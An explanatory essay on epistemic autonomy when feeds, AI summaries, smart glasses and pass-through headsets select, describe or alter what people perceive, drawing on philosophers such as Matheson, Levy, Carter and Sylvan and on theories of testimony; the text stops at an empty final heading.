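# Epistemic autonomy when AI filters and edits what people perceive

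## How devices and AI systems come between people and what they perceive

Epistemic autonomy is a person's control over what they look into, whom they believe and when they change their mind. Philosophers disagree about how much a person can depend on other people and on tools and still have it. The subject now matters in practice because AI systems handle much of what people see, hear and read before it reaches them. Social media companies use software to pick and order posts for each user. Search engines show a machine-written summary above the pages it draws on. Glasses with a camera and a language model can describe a street to the person walking down it, and some headsets show the street only as video, which software can alter. AI-mediated perception is the general name for seeing, hearing or reading about the world through a system that selects, describes or changes what arrives.

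A shopper looking for a kettle might wear AI glasses in a shop with forty kettles on the shelves. The glasses enlarge the labels on three of them and show her bare wall where an advertising poster hangs at the end of the aisle. When she picks up a kettle, a voice in her ear sums up the reviews and says that buyers like it and a few mention the lid. Glasses on sale in late 2026 can't remove the poster, but every part of this scene exists somewhere, if only in a laboratory. The scene contains five different operations.

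| Operation | What the system does | In the shop | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting | Picks some items and leaves out the rest | Three kettles of forty get a label | Filtering |
| Ranking | Orders items or makes some more prominent | The top-scoring kettle gets the largest label | Filtering |
| Describing | Puts something into words, or condenses other people's words | The spoken summary of reviews | Editing |
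| Removing | Takes out something that is really there | The poster disappears | Editing |
| Replacing | Puts something else in its place | Bare wall fills the gap | Editing |

Filtering means choosing which parts of the world or of the available information reach the user, without altering them. Editing means changing what reaches the user by adding, removing, replacing or rewording. The two can overlap. Choosing three kettles is filtering, but enlarging a label is also a small edit, because the shopper sees a label larger than the one on the shelf. Describing counts as editing because the shopper hears sentences that no reviewer wrote.

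Leaving an item out of a list affects people's beliefs differently from removing an object from their view. People know that ten search results are not the whole web, so a page's absence from the results is weak evidence that the page does not exist. But they assume that their view of a store aisle shows what is there. When a device edits a poster out of a shopper's view, she sees bare wall and will believe, if she thinks about it at all, that no poster hangs there.

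### Feeds and summaries

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items, such as posts or videos, for each user. A large platform holds too many posts to score every one whenever someone opens the app, so the work goes in stages. A fast search narrows millions of posts to some hundreds or thousands of candidates, for instance posts from accounts the user follows and posts that people with similar histories liked. A statistical model then estimates, from past behavior, how likely this user is to like each candidate, reply to it, share it or watch it to the end. In a common design, the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

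score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Suppose a like counts as 1 and a reply as 10. Post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, which gives a score of 0.20. Post B has a 15% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply, which gives 0.17. Post A ranks first, although the user is more likely to like post B. The company chooses the weights, and if it made a reply worth 5, post B would rank first. Further rules space out posts by the same author and insert advertisements. The platform logs the user's reactions and uses them as training data for later predictions.

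That sum doesn't account for whether a post is true or important unless the company adds a term for it. But an ordinary feed shows each post as its author wrote it, so it filters posts without editing them.

AI summaries both filter and edit what people perceive. They are condensed versions of sources, written by a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. In a search engine, the process usually begins with retrieval, in which the system turns the user's question into one or more searches, picks passages from the results and places them in the model's input with an instruction to answer from them. The model then generates the answer a word or part of a word at a time, based on the passages, the answer so far and patterns from training. Because the passages are only one of these influences, a "may" in a source can become a "does"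 in the summary, or the summary can include a detail that none of the passages contains.

A summary can also mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose an AI system summarizes a kettle's 400 reviews for a shopper but passes only 40 of them to the model. Six of the 40 report that the lid came off while they were pouring boiling water. "A few mention the lid" would be accurate, but it leaves out the hazard, which the shopper would have wanted to know about. She cannot tell from the summary alone whether the system didn't retrieve that detail, the model left it out, or the reviewers never gave it.

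### Why a clear lens cannot hide a poster

The simplest AI glasses have no display. Rojas (2026) describes one such pair, built by Google and Samsung, in *Warby Parker sets November 12 preorder date for smart glasses*. A camera and microphones pick up what the wearer sees and hears, Google's Gemini model processes it through a connected phone, and the wearer hears the response through speakers in the frame. Such glasses can select and describe what they pick up, but they don't change the wearer's view.

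Augmented reality (AR) places computer-generated content in the user's view of their real surroundings. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, sells AR glasses called SPECS. GeekRadar's *Snap SPECS start shipping. Continuous AR lasts about an hour* (2026) describes how they work. One camera maps the space around the wearer and four infrared cameras track the hands. One processor processes the camera images and another runs the apps. Small displays send light through waveguides, thin layers in the lenses that steer it sideways and then out toward the eyes. The wearer sees the room with graphics in it, inside a display area 51 degrees wide. The glasses must redraw the graphics very quickly to keep them in place as the head turns, and Snap's *Introducing SPECS Augmented Reality Glasses* (2026) puts the delay between a movement and the updated image at 7 milliseconds.

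All of this adds light. The light from the room comes through the lens whatever the software does:

light at the eye = (share the lens lets through × light from the room) + light from the display

The display can add light but cannot remove it. Suppose the lens lets through 80% of the light, a white poster sends 100 units toward the shopper and the dark wall around it sends 20. The poster reaches her eye at 80 and the wall at 16. To make the poster match the wall, the display would have to remove 64 units. It can only wash the poster out with a bright graphic laid over it. Snap says the lenses in SPECS shift from clear to tinted in ten seconds, but a tint across the lens darkens the poster and the wall together. Some see-through displays add a layer that dims separate patches, though the patches have blurred edges because the layer is too close for the eye to focus on. Snap says in its announcement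 that SPECS "aren't designed to replace the world", and the optics also limit their ability to do so.

A pass-through headset shuts out the room's light and shows the surroundings as live camera video on screens in front of the eyes. Everything the wearer sees comes from the display, so software can set any point of the view to any color, darker or lighter than the real thing. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that Apple's Vision Pro maps the room with cameras, depth sensors and a laser scanner, picks out real surfaces to serve as anchors, and tracks the head precisely enough to hold virtual objects still as the wearer moves. Meta's Quest 3 works in a similar way.

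Augmented reality (AR) can add a virtual vase to a real table more easily than it can remove a real one. AR that hides or fades real objects is called diminished reality, and it needs several extra steps. The software has to find the object in the video, trace its outline and replace it with something plausible, because a view has no blank spaces. The replacement may come from earlier frames that show the wall behind the object, or from a model's guess at what the wall looks like. The software must also update the replacement dozens of times a second as the head moves, matching the lighting and keeping the two eyes' views consistent.

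### Annotating a view and altering a model of the world

Louis Rosenberg, who worked on early AR at a US Air Force laboratory in the 1990s, thinks the important distinction is between annotating what a person sees and altering the person's mental model of their surroundings. He bases this on distal attribution, the process by which the brain assigns a sensation to something in the world. When a hiker sets a walking stick down in mud, the hiker feels a change in the hand but perceives soft ground a step ahead, because the brain has assigned the sensation to the far end of the stick. The brain can also assign a sensation to the wrong place, or not assign it at all. For example, a film shown on a living-room wall may show people in a room, but no viewer concludes that the house has an extra room behind the wall.

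On this account, a floating label resembles the film, because the wearer reads it as something laid over the world. A virtual object that passes for part of the room resembles the mud, because the wearer adjusts to it without deciding to. Rosenberg says that for this to happen, virtual objects must line up with real ones in three dimensions, the user must be able to handle both naturally, the two must affect each other in believable ways, and sight, sound and touch must agree in time. In the Air Force work, a delay of as little as 70 milliseconds between the senses could spoil the effect. A virtual book that sinks into a real desk also spoils it. Rosenberg does not list high picture quality as a requirement, and a room too dark to see the furniture clearly still seems as real as a bright one.

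Rosenberg's worries follow from this. One person wearing a device might see an advertisement for a sports bar on a passer-by's jersey, while another sees none. A shop might brighten the aisle of expensive goods for customers it expects to spend more, and a city might hide homeless encampments behind virtual construction fences. Rosenberg also describes a feedback loop in which the system tries to influence the wearer, detects the reaction from gaze or expression, adjusts and tries again. Feeds already run a slower version of this loop using clicks and viewing time. The jersey, aisle and fence examples are projections of what someone could build. The laboratory findings behind them concern when virtual objects feel real, and do not establish how often a wearer in a street or shop would be fooled.

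The distinction is useful, but it doesn't sort devices as neatly as Rosenberg suggests when he puts smart glasses on the harmless side. SPECS have clear lenses and still anchor graphics to places in the room, so the optics don't rule out a wearer mistaking an added object for a real one, at least in dim light. Clear lenses do prevent the glasses from cleanly removing real objects from view. More importantly, a person can form false beliefs even when their perception is accurate. The shopper may believe the voice in her ear even though she knows it isn't part of the kettle.

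### What people can buy in late 2026

Most of the autumn's launches were glasses, mostly the kinds that describe or annotate what the wearer sees. Google opened pre-orders on 12 November for its pair, which has a 12-megapixel camera and frames by Warby Parker and Gentle Monster, according to Izadi (2026) in *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*. Samsung's version starts at $395 and ships on 10 December in the United States and South Korea, according to Gizchina's *Samsung Gemini Glasses Ship Dec 10 From $395* (2026). Meta's glasses with a built-in screen, already sold in the United States, were due for wider release in October, according to Henderson (2026) in *Meta Ray-Ban Display finally coming to the UK and Europe*. Xreal's Aura also went on sale in late October. Tate (2026), in *The Xreal Aura smartglasses are now on sale*, called it the first of its kind to run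 on Android XR, Google's operating system for glasses and headsets.

Snap's Specs come closest to the shopper's glasses, but their battery life shows how far off all-day AR is. Snap rates the battery at up to eight hours for listening, up to four for mixed use and just under one for continuous AR; a reviewer cited by GeekRadar got 45 to 50 minutes. Snap began shipping Specs to customers on 3 December at $2,195 a pair, and new online orders should start shipping in early 2027. *Snap confirms initial shipments of Specs glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes early reviews as mixed. The uses that Snap advertises, such as directions, measurements and a virtual screen for work, all add something to the view.

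Pass-through headsets, the devices that could edit a whole scene, have had a worse year. *Apple's Next Vision Headset on 'Life Support,' Says Report* (Quintet, 2026) relays a report that, as of September, the headset had no guarantee of a release and Apple had already scrapped four earlier designs. *Apple's smart glasses predicted for 2027, upgraded Apple Vision Pro 2028* (AppleInsider, 2026) gives a more hopeful forecast, with Apple's first smart glasses arriving by the end of 2027 and an upgraded headset in 2028. In ordinary use, pass-through headsets place windows and objects over the camera video and leave most of it unaltered. Researchers have built prototypes that change how real objects look or remove them from view at a user's request, but full real-time editing of one's surroundings is not yet common among consumers.

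Feeds and AI summaries, by contrast, are already part of everyday life and need no special hardware. So at the end of 2026, most people encounter filtering in their feeds, and the editing they encounter is mostly of words.

### What could be wrong with it

A device or AI system doesn't threaten epistemic autonomy merely by coming between people and what they perceive. Glasses bend light before it reaches the eye, newspaper editors have always left out most of the day's events, and nearly everything anyone knows about history or medicine came from somebody else. A person who refused every intermediary would know very little and would hardly have more control over their own beliefs.

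The idea of justification, from the theory of knowledge, helps explain what might be objectionable about AI that filters or edits what people perceive. A belief is justified when the person has good grounds for it or, on another view, when it comes from a reliable process. A justified belief can still be false. If a departure board is nearly always right, a traveler has good reason to go to the platform it shows, even on a day when it is wrong.

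A defeater is information that removes or weakens a belief's justification. Suppose a traveler believes a train leaves from platform 4 because the departure board lists it there. Some defeaters are evidence that the belief is false, such as an empty platform at departure time. Others cast doubt on the source, such as a guard's remark that the board froze an hour ago.

The shopper's beliefs about kettles may be well justified if her glasses are reliable. If she learned that manufacturers pay for the enlarged labels, she would have a defeater for her belief that those three kettles suit her best. But the glasses also control part of what she could learn. If the poster they hid at the end of the aisle had been a recall notice for the kettle in her hand, she would have seen only a bare wall and had no reason to look again.

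## What epistemic autonomy is and what it requires

The shopper who never sees the recall notice has not reasoned badly. Whether she has lost control of her own beliefs depends on what that control requires. Philosophers' answers range from relying on nobody else to relying on other people and tools in the right way.

### Relying on nobody

On the strictest view of epistemic autonomy, people govern their own beliefs only when they work everything out for themselves. Kant, in *What Is Enlightenment?*, blamed laziness and cowardice for keeping most people from using their own understanding, and gave the example of someone who relies on a book instead of thinking for himself. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on epistemic autonomy, Matheson and Lougheed find a similar demand earlier, in Descartes, who told inquirers not to rely on other people's ideas, and in Locke, who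 held that other people's opinions give us no knowledge even when they are true.

Nobody can live without taking other people's word for some things. Matheson and Lougheed cite Elizabeth Fricker, who thinks that a person who took nobody's word for anything would be paranoid, badly lacking in cognitive ability or deeply incoherent. The shopper fails a standard of complete self-reliance even before she puts the glasses on. She takes the wattage from the box and the price from the shelf, and she knows what a watt is because a teacher told her. Because the standard rules out relying on both the printed price and the doctored wall, it doesn't help to tell them apart.

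Thomas Scanlon proposed a weaker requirement, which Matheson and Lougheed quote with approval. In his view, an autonomous person may rely on someone else's judgment, but must be ready to give independent reasons for thinking it likely to be right, and must weigh it against contrary evidence. So the shopper can believe the voice in her ear without testing the claim herself, provided she has some reason to trust it besides its own assurances. (How much reason she needs is a question about justification by testimony.) Weighing contrary evidence is harder for her, because the glasses may be hiding it.

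### Managing one's own inquiry

Matheson's *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* places autonomy between two characters, the Maverick and the Codependent. The Maverick insists on figuring everything out alone, so he knows little and keeps mistakes that a friend would have caught. The Codependent hands nearly every question to someone else, including the question of whom to ask. A person with the virtue of autonomy judges well when to think for herself and when to rely on others, inquires accordingly, and does so because she cares about the truth.

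On this account, an autonomous person controls her inquiry. Matheson doubts that people can choose their beliefs directly, and compares belief to the outcome of a job application, where the applicant controls the application but not the employer's decision. The person's judgments also have to be good ones, so sincere effort isn't enough. Endorsing the authorities she follows isn't enough either. Matheson borrows the case of Harriet, who is content to serve her husband because the people around her have taught her that she is his inferior. Harriet endorses this principle, but only because she was indoctrinated.

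It is puzzling why an amateur should ever think for herself when an expert is available. In *Why Think for Yourself?*, Matheson (2022) imagines Stan, who hears on the radio that Wayne Gretzky would lead the National Hockey League in career points even without his 894 goals. If Stan went through the old box scores himself, he would waste his time and probably miscount. Matheson accepts that deferring is the better way to get the answer in such cases, but thinks that working through the reasons can bring understanding, which nobody can give another person just by telling them the answer.

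It also helps with defeaters. Levy (2023) describes this part of Matheson's case in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, a critique of the whole ideal. A person who accepted a conclusion on trust can't tell whether the expert had already allowed for an apparent problem. If a friend tells the shopper that the lid on her kettle comes loose, she doesn't know whether this is the same complaint about the lid that the summary she relied on mentioned.

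On Matheson's account, the shopper does well if she relies on reviewers for boiling times and badly if she picks the kettle with the largest label. Matheson distinguishes autonomy as a virtue from autonomy as a right, meaning freedom from interference in one's inquiry. The poster concerns autonomy as a right, because the shopper may fully have the virtue and still suffer interference with the information that reaches her.

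Controlling someone's evidence can be defended as a way to improve their beliefs, a practice called epistemic paternalism. Matheson and Lougheed discuss the example of judges who keep prejudicial evidence from jurors to help them reach a true verdict. A company might defend hiding misleading advertisements on these grounds, but not hiding a recall notice.

### Whether to give up the ideal

Levy thinks "autonomy" is the wrong name for thinking well among other people. He imagines a planet whose philosophers praise a virtue called "shouting down", which they define as refusing to listen to others. When a visitor objects, they explain that the virtue means refusing at the right time and to the right degree, which usually requires listening respectfully. Even with that definition, the name still encourages people to interrupt. Levy thinks "autonomy" is similarly misleading as a name for a virtue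 that mostly consists in thinking with others or deferring to them, and he suspects that it makes calls to "do your own research" seem more respectable. He would replace it with "intellectual interdependence", a term he takes from the philosopher Heather Battaly.

People who depend on others for knowledge still have much to judge for themselves. Levy distinguishes mere deference from intelligent deference, in which a person looks for signs of competence, asks whether the experts agree, considers whether the speaker shares her values and notices when a claim is implausible. He argues that even deciding to withhold judgment depends on others. For example, someone who forms a confident belief about intelligent life on other planets goes wrong partly because she has not listened to the experts who could tell her that nobody knows.

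Matheson defends the name "autonomy". Telling the Maverick to be more autonomous sounds odd, but so does telling a reckless person to be more courageous, and nobody thinks courage needs renaming. People mostly err toward cowardice and toward letting others think for them, so the names describe what most people need more of. There is also some evidence that groups reason better when a few members are obstinate. Levy answers that dissent helps when institutions such as peer review channel it, and that this counts as thinking together.

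Much of this dispute is about which mistake is more common, and both philosophers would give the shopper nearly the same advice. But Levy's list of cues makes it clearer than Matheson's account does that deferring intelligently depends on the cues available as well as the willingness to use them. A shopper reading reviews can see that one writer has owned the kettle for two years and another seems to have been paid. A spoken summary that merges the two into "buyers like it" removes those cues, even if she is as willing to defer intelligently as before.

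Levy once wanted to drop the word "autonomy" but has since returned to it. In *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, Carter and Levy (2026) reject the Cartesian picture of a self-sufficient knower and argue that any epistemic autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people and on tools and technology. They hold that people manage both their beliefs and their attention through collaboration, trust and the influence of others, so that autonomy is social and "deeply scaffolded".

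A scaffold, in this sense, is an outside support that a person's self-government depends on. According to the University of Oxford's *Epistemic Autonomy* page, the project behind the book includes information, cognitive tools and other people among these supports, and examines when support becomes paternalism. Catherine Elgin takes a related view in a 2025 book. According to New Books Network's *Epistemic Ecology*, she argues that individuals rely on shared standards to correct themselves and also contribute to those standards, so autonomy and interdependence strengthen each other.

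If this is right, taking the glasses off does not necessarily increase autonomy. A shopper with poor eyesight who uses them to read the small print has more control over her inquiry than she had without them. It is harder to say which kinds of dependence reduce that control, and Carter had already worked on an extreme case.

### Mr. Truetemp and the implanted thermometer

In *Epistemic Autonomy and Externalism*, Carter (2020) considers beliefs that a device causes directly, and argues that a belief must be autonomous to count as knowledge. He starts from a thought experiment that Keith Lehrer published in 1990. A surgeon implants a device in Mr. Truetemp's head that measures the temperature accurately and generates thoughts about it. Truetemp doesn't know the device is there. It makes him think, correctly, that the temperature is 104 degrees and accept the thought without reflection. Most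 epistemologists deny that he knows the temperature, even though the device is very reliable.

They disagree about why. Lehrer thought that Truetemp lacks the further belief that the source of his temperature thoughts is reliable. William Alston thought that he lacks a good reason for his temperature belief. Carter answers both by imagining a device that also compels Truetemp to believe whatever each says is missing and to base his temperature belief on it. Carter argues that if one compelled belief is not knowledge, supporting it with another compelled belief does not make it knowledge.

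John Greco and Duncan Pritchard explained the case differently. They argued that knowledge has to come from an ability that is integrated with the rest of a person's mind, and the implant works on its own. In response, Carter imagines a super-deluxe model that also rewires Truetemp's mind to integrate the ability. He thinks a more advanced device could meet any further condition of this kind that philosophers add, while still bypassing Truetemp's own thinking. Carter concludes that knowledge requires autonomy as a separate condition.

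Consent does not give a person epistemic autonomy. A driver who crashes while on hallucinogens is morally responsible if he chose to take them, but not if someone forced him to. But Truetemp would know no more about the temperature if he had paid the surgeon himself. Carter allows that it might matter if Truetemp also learned how the device works. The same point applies to a common defense of filtering technology, that users chose it. Buying the glasses may make the shopper partly responsible for what happens to her beliefs, but it does not by itself make those beliefs knowledge.

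Carter then argues that a belief's autonomy can't depend only on a person's present state of mind. He imagines psychological twins, Ann and Beth, who both believe that Cicero's scribe was called Tiro. Ann read it in a book, while Beth believes it because scientists brainwashed her until her mind matched Ann's on all matters of Roman history. Carter finds it clear that only Ann's belief is autonomous, even though their present thoughts don't differ.

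He also rejects an approach he adapts from John Christman's work on personal autonomy, which counts a belief as autonomous if the person would not feel alienated from it after learning where it came from. A Truetemp who liked the idea of becoming a cyborg would welcome the news of his implant, but his enthusiasm would not turn the belief it gave him into knowledge. A man who was mistreated by a weather forecaster as a child might feel alienated from a good belief because it came from a forecaster.

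Carter's own answer looks at the belief's history. In compressed form:

belief lacks autonomy = (its acquisition bypassed or preempted the person's cognitive competences) and (she therefore cannot easily enough shed it)

Carter adds each qualification to handle a particular case. "Preempted" covers a device that surgeons install in infancy, before the child has any competences to bypass. A competence, in the sense Carter takes from Ernest Sosa, is an ability to get at the truth when in proper shape and in a suitable situation. Carter says "competences" because a Truetemp who chose his future implanted beliefs while drunk, or by flipping a coin in a room without books, would have used his faculties only trivially. "Easily enough" rules out freak escapes, such as one caused by a lightning bolt that rearranges Truetemp's brain.

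A belief fails only if both conditions hold. Carter describes a Truetemp who can drop his temperature beliefs at will. This man freely examines one of them, discovers that the device is reliable and keeps the belief. Carter thinks he may well know the temperature, even though the belief arrived by a bypass.

The spoken summary clearly passes this test, because the shopper hears it, understands it and can decide that it sounds like advertising copy. The bare wall is a harder case. Her eyes and brain work normally, but a view with a false wall in it is arguably not a suitable situation for using them, so suppose that the glasses do bypass her competence. Can she give up the belief that nothing hangs there? She would do so at once if another customer mentioned the poster. But Carter explains his "easily enough" clause with a belief that a person would not give up in any normal course of competent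 inquiry, and if the glasses hide the poster from every angle, she may not give up hers. The answer depends on whether being able to revise a belief means being ready to respond to evidence or having a realistic chance of meeting it.

### Is autonomy a separate ingredient of knowledge?

Carter developed the argument in a 2022 book, which reviewers have criticized from both sides. Tweedt, in *Autonomous knowledge*, takes the shedding clause to mean readiness to respond to evidence, and argues that it counts too many beliefs as autonomous. A device could rewire a man's whole mind and give him a disposition to drop beliefs when the evidence goes against them. His implanted beliefs would then count as autonomous, although Carter denies that they are. Tweedt would delete the clause, but that would also seem to deny autonomy to the Truetemp who examined his belief and kept it, unless his later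 scrutiny could make up for how he acquired it.

Tweedt also asks whether Carter is too strict about devices. A student who picks a professor she considers reliable and then passively absorbs the lectures still learns things, and it is not obvious why a person who consents to a reliable implant should do worse. Carter concedes that someone who has had an implant long enough to calibrate it and learn where it misfires can have know-how through it. Tweedt replies that this makes autonomy look like ordinary skill. Even so, the concession is important for people with removable devices, since a wearer who has learned that her glasses misread dim labels is better placed than one who first put them on this morning.

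Sylvan, in *On the Autonomy of (Some) Knowledge*, agrees that autonomy is important to knowledge but denies that it is a separate requirement. On Sosa's theory, a person knows something when her belief is accurate because of her competence. If a device bypasses her competence, the resulting belief already fails to be knowledge. Sylvan argues that Carter can't avoid this objection by imagining a device that compels someone to use her own competence, because that description is as incoherent as a compelled belief that meets Carter's own definition of autonomy.

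Sylvan is also unpersuaded by the case of the twins. If Beth matches Ann, Beth's belief now draws on the same rational capacities as Ann's, and Beth may know who Cicero's scribe was despite the strange way she came to believe it. If brainwashing still sustains Beth's belief, the two women do not match.

Sylvan's objection is strong, and it probably means that Carter has not shown autonomy to be independent of the other requirements for knowledge. But it makes little difference to the shopper's case, because Carter and Sylvan both look for the same fault, a belief that the believer neither forms nor keeps through any competence of her own.

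### Losing autonomy by degrees

Few devices resemble the implant, and most dependence on AI is partial. In *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026) treat autonomy as a matter of degree. They list four typical features, each of which a person can have more or less of: figuring things out oneself, trusting others for good reason, forming beliefs without bypassing one's competences, and believing conscientiously.

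Bracker and van Woudenberg give the example of Agnes, who uses the writing assistant Grammarly. At nine she has minimal autonomy in using it, but as a professional editor she keeps a high degree of autonomy because she is competent and understands AI. They also describe "autonomy self-deception", in which people keep an illusion of competence while becoming dependent. If a retired appliance repairer and a student buying his first kettle both hear "a few mention the lid", the repairer checks the hinge and the student simply pays. After a year of shopping this way, the student may believe that he has become good at choosing appliances.

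The account fits ordinary cases better than any all-or-nothing definition, but it does not settle how to weigh the features against one another. Suppose a shopper trusts her glasses for excellent reasons but figures out almost nothing herself. She scores high on one feature and low on another, and philosophers who value independence will rate her autonomy differently than Levy does.

Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, discusses what happens after a belief has formed. He adapts an example about Claire, who grew up among racists, absorbed their belief in white superiority and now learns that science doesn't support it. AI could make it harder for her to change her mind in three ways. A propagandist could use it to profile her and send her racist material. Personalized feeds could leave her in an epistemic bubble, where she doesn't encounter other views, or help sustain an echo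 chamber, whose members learn to distrust outsiders. And AI tools could make statistics the default kind of knowledge, so that she finds a correlation between skin color and success in her society and takes it as support for her belief, even though it doesn't show what causes success.

Claire stays free to change her mind in all three situations. Coeckelbergh compares her to a customer in a supermarket that displays some products prominently. The customer can still choose other products, but doing so takes more effort. Likewise, keeping her old belief takes Claire less effort than changing it. This point about effort fills a gap in Carter's definition. Claire's belief might pass that definition because she can shed it, even though each day online makes shedding it harder. However, Coeckelbergh argues from an imagined case and does not measure how much harder feeds make it to revise a belief.

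### Why a changed opinion is not lost autonomy

Everyone's beliefs have outside causes. Sylvan mentions the philosopher Jason Stanley, who says he knows the value of democracy only because of his ideology and upbringing. Sylvan does not think these origins keep the belief from being knowledge. The test is whether the person's reason now sustains the belief. Even state propaganda can pass on knowledge. For example, a North Korean who trusts state television out of patriotism can still learn tomorrow's weather from it.

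An observer therefore can't detect a loss of autonomy just by seeing that an AI system changed someone's opinion. Imagine two shoppers who hear the same summary and switch from a steel kettle to a glass one. The first hears that the steel handle gets hot, remembers burning her hand on a similar one and reads two of the reviews. The second switches because his smart glasses gave the glass kettle a brighter label, but he doesn't realize this and would say he preferred its shape. Their opinions changed equally, but only the first shopper responded to evidence, as an autonomous person should.

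People can also become less autonomous without changing their opinions. If Claire's feed keeps her from seeing any good argument against her belief, she loses some autonomy, but a survey would show no change in her views.

### Four questions about a filter

These accounts do not combine into a single definition, but they suggest four practical questions about any system that filters or edits what a person perceives.

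- *Does the user know of the influence?* Lehrer's Truetemp does not, so he never thinks of checking a thermometer. Tweedt reports a related idea from Carter's book, a new kind of defeater: evidence that a belief is not autonomous, as when an FBI official tells a man that his memory is an implant. A user who doesn't know of an influence lacks the warning that such evidence would give.
- *Can they check it?* This comes from Scanlon's demand for independent reasons. It requires a route to the facts that does not run through the same system.
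- *Can they revise the resulting belief?* Carter supplies the question, and Coeckelbergh the reminder to ask what revision costs as well as whether it is possible.
- *Do they control the filter?* Kawall (2024), in *Epistemic Autonomy and the Shaping of Our Epistemic Lives*, argues that autonomy includes choosing one's questions, sources, methods and goals. One of his examples is an indigenous student at a compulsory residential school, who may gain real knowledge there but can't pursue it in her own language or by her community's methods.

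The answers differ for two of the things that the glasses do to the shopper.

| Question | Spoken summary of reviews | Hidden poster |
|---|---|---|
| Does she know of the influence? | Yes, though not which reviews it draws on | No |
| Can she check it? | Yes, by reading the reviews | Yes, by taking the glasses off, but she has no reason to |
| Can she revise the belief? | Yes | Yes, if someone tells her about the poster |
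| Does she control the filter? | Partly: she can ask about the lid but doesn't choose the reviews | Only if she chose what to hide |

Lacking one element of epistemic autonomy, such as control over a filter, does not show that someone has lost her autonomy. A newspaper reader does not control what the editor leaves out, but she knows that editors leave things out, can buy a rival paper and can change her mind. Being able to check information and revise beliefs probably matters more than control. A person who can do both can correct for a filter she never chose, while a person who set up her own filter may still be unable to find out what it removed.

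The shopper might, for instance, have told the glasses to hide all advertising. She would then know that any wall that looked bare could have a poster on it. If she kept that in mind, she would have a defeater for her belief that nothing hangs at the end of the aisle. But she still would not know that this particular poster was a recall notice, or that the software had classified it as an advertisement.

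## When trusting a source or an instrument is justified

The shopper who told her glasses to hide advertising knows that a wall that looks bare may have an advertisement on it. Someone who hears a spoken AI summary of reviews has no such specific warning, but still needs grounds for believing it. Philosophers have separate accounts of when it is reasonable to believe a person and when to believe an instrument. An AI summary is worded like a person's but comes from a machine, so both accounts seem to apply. It is less clear which account applies to an altered view, because the person looking at it may not think of it as a source.

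### Believing what people say

Testimony, in philosophy, means coming to believe something because a speaker or writer says so. Hardly anyone denies that people learn this way. Hume wrote that there is "no species of reasoning more common, more useful ..." than reasoning from testimony (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*). Philosophers disagree about what makes such a belief justified.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* introduces the problem with two cases. In the first, a friend who is a reliable sports reporter tells you that your team won last night. In the second, a stranger tells you the same thing, and you have no reason to doubt him but no idea whether he usually tells the truth. You are clearly justified in believing your friend, but it is much less clear whether you are justified in believing the stranger.

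Reductionists, including Hume and Elizabeth Fricker, think that a hearer needs positive reasons to regard the speaker as reliable, and that those reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. The hearer must also have no undefeated defeater, which is a reason for doubt that nothing else she knows overrides. For example, a guard's remark that the departure board froze an hour ago is no longer a reason to doubt the board if the traveler has just watched it update. The position is called reductionism because it reduces justification by testimony to perception, memory and inference. You hear the words, remember that such reports have usually been right, and infer that this one is too.

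Global reductionists say that trusting testimony requires evidence that people generally tell the truth, but it is hard to see how anyone could get that evidence without relying on testimony. Checking Alice's word by asking Bill, and Bill's by asking Carly, still relies on what people say, and few people have personally verified much history or medicine. Most people are also reliable about which music they like but less so about politics, so a single verdict on testimony in general means little. Fricker's local reductionism instead requires the hearer to have reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular occasion. For example, you might trust a friend's announcement of a new puppy because you visited after earlier announcements and found a puppy each time. Critics reply that three-year-olds seem justified in believing their parents without such evidence. A traveler who asks a stranger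 the way to her hotel also seems justified in believing the answer, though she knows almost nothing about him.

Non-reductionists, including Thomas Reid, Tyler Burge and C. A. J. Coady, hold that a hearer has a presumptive right to believe what people say unless she has an undefeated defeater. Some add that she must stay alert for defeaters. Reid thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and have some sense of when to distrust a speaker, so they may trust testimony by default, as they trust perception. The usual objection is that this permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. She has no reason to doubt the notebook, but believing it would be irrational because she also has no reason to trust it.

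Hybrid views split the work. The hearer needs some reasons, enough that believing is not irrational, and the speaker must in fact be reliable.

This dispute reflects a disagreement about autonomy. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, anti-reductionists accuse their opponents of granting knowledge only to people who evaluate testimony for themselves. Anti-reductionists think most of what anyone knows depends on belonging to a community of knowers. This view is close to Levy's complaint about the ideal of autonomy.

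A shopper using new glasses for the first time is like the traveler asking a stranger for directions, but Reid's reason for trusting the stranger doesn't apply to the glasses. People may be naturally disposed to tell the truth, whereas a language model's tendency to produce true sentences comes from its training and its developer's decisions, which vary from product to product. So even someone who accepts Reid's view of human speakers has reason to want evidence about the system's reliability. Fricker's local standard also suits AI better than a global one, since a system that summarizes kettle reviews well may do badly with drug interactions.

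### Reading an instrument

A person who looks at a thermometer and concludes that the room is at 26 degrees has an instrument-based belief, one formed by relying on a device's readout. Ernest Sosa, whose theory of knowledge Carter and Sylvan both draw on, has set conditions for such beliefs, which Iizuka (2024) summarizes in *Taking It Not at Face Value*. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have a non-arbitrary basis for assuming that it is. For example, she might have seen it give good results many times, or other people might have told her that it works.

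This account doesn't require the thermometer to know anything, intend anything or answer for its mistakes, which makes it attractive for machines of all kinds. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller object that no instrument is perfectly accurate, so a reliability requirement would rule out nearly every belief based on one. Iizuka replies that they have misdescribed the belief. Someone who glances at a clock showing 1:55:06 believes it is about five to two, which can be true even if the clock is slightly off. People also interpret readings rather than accept them to the last digit, as when a driver who knows his fuel gauge reads low allows for the error.

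### Where an AI summary fits

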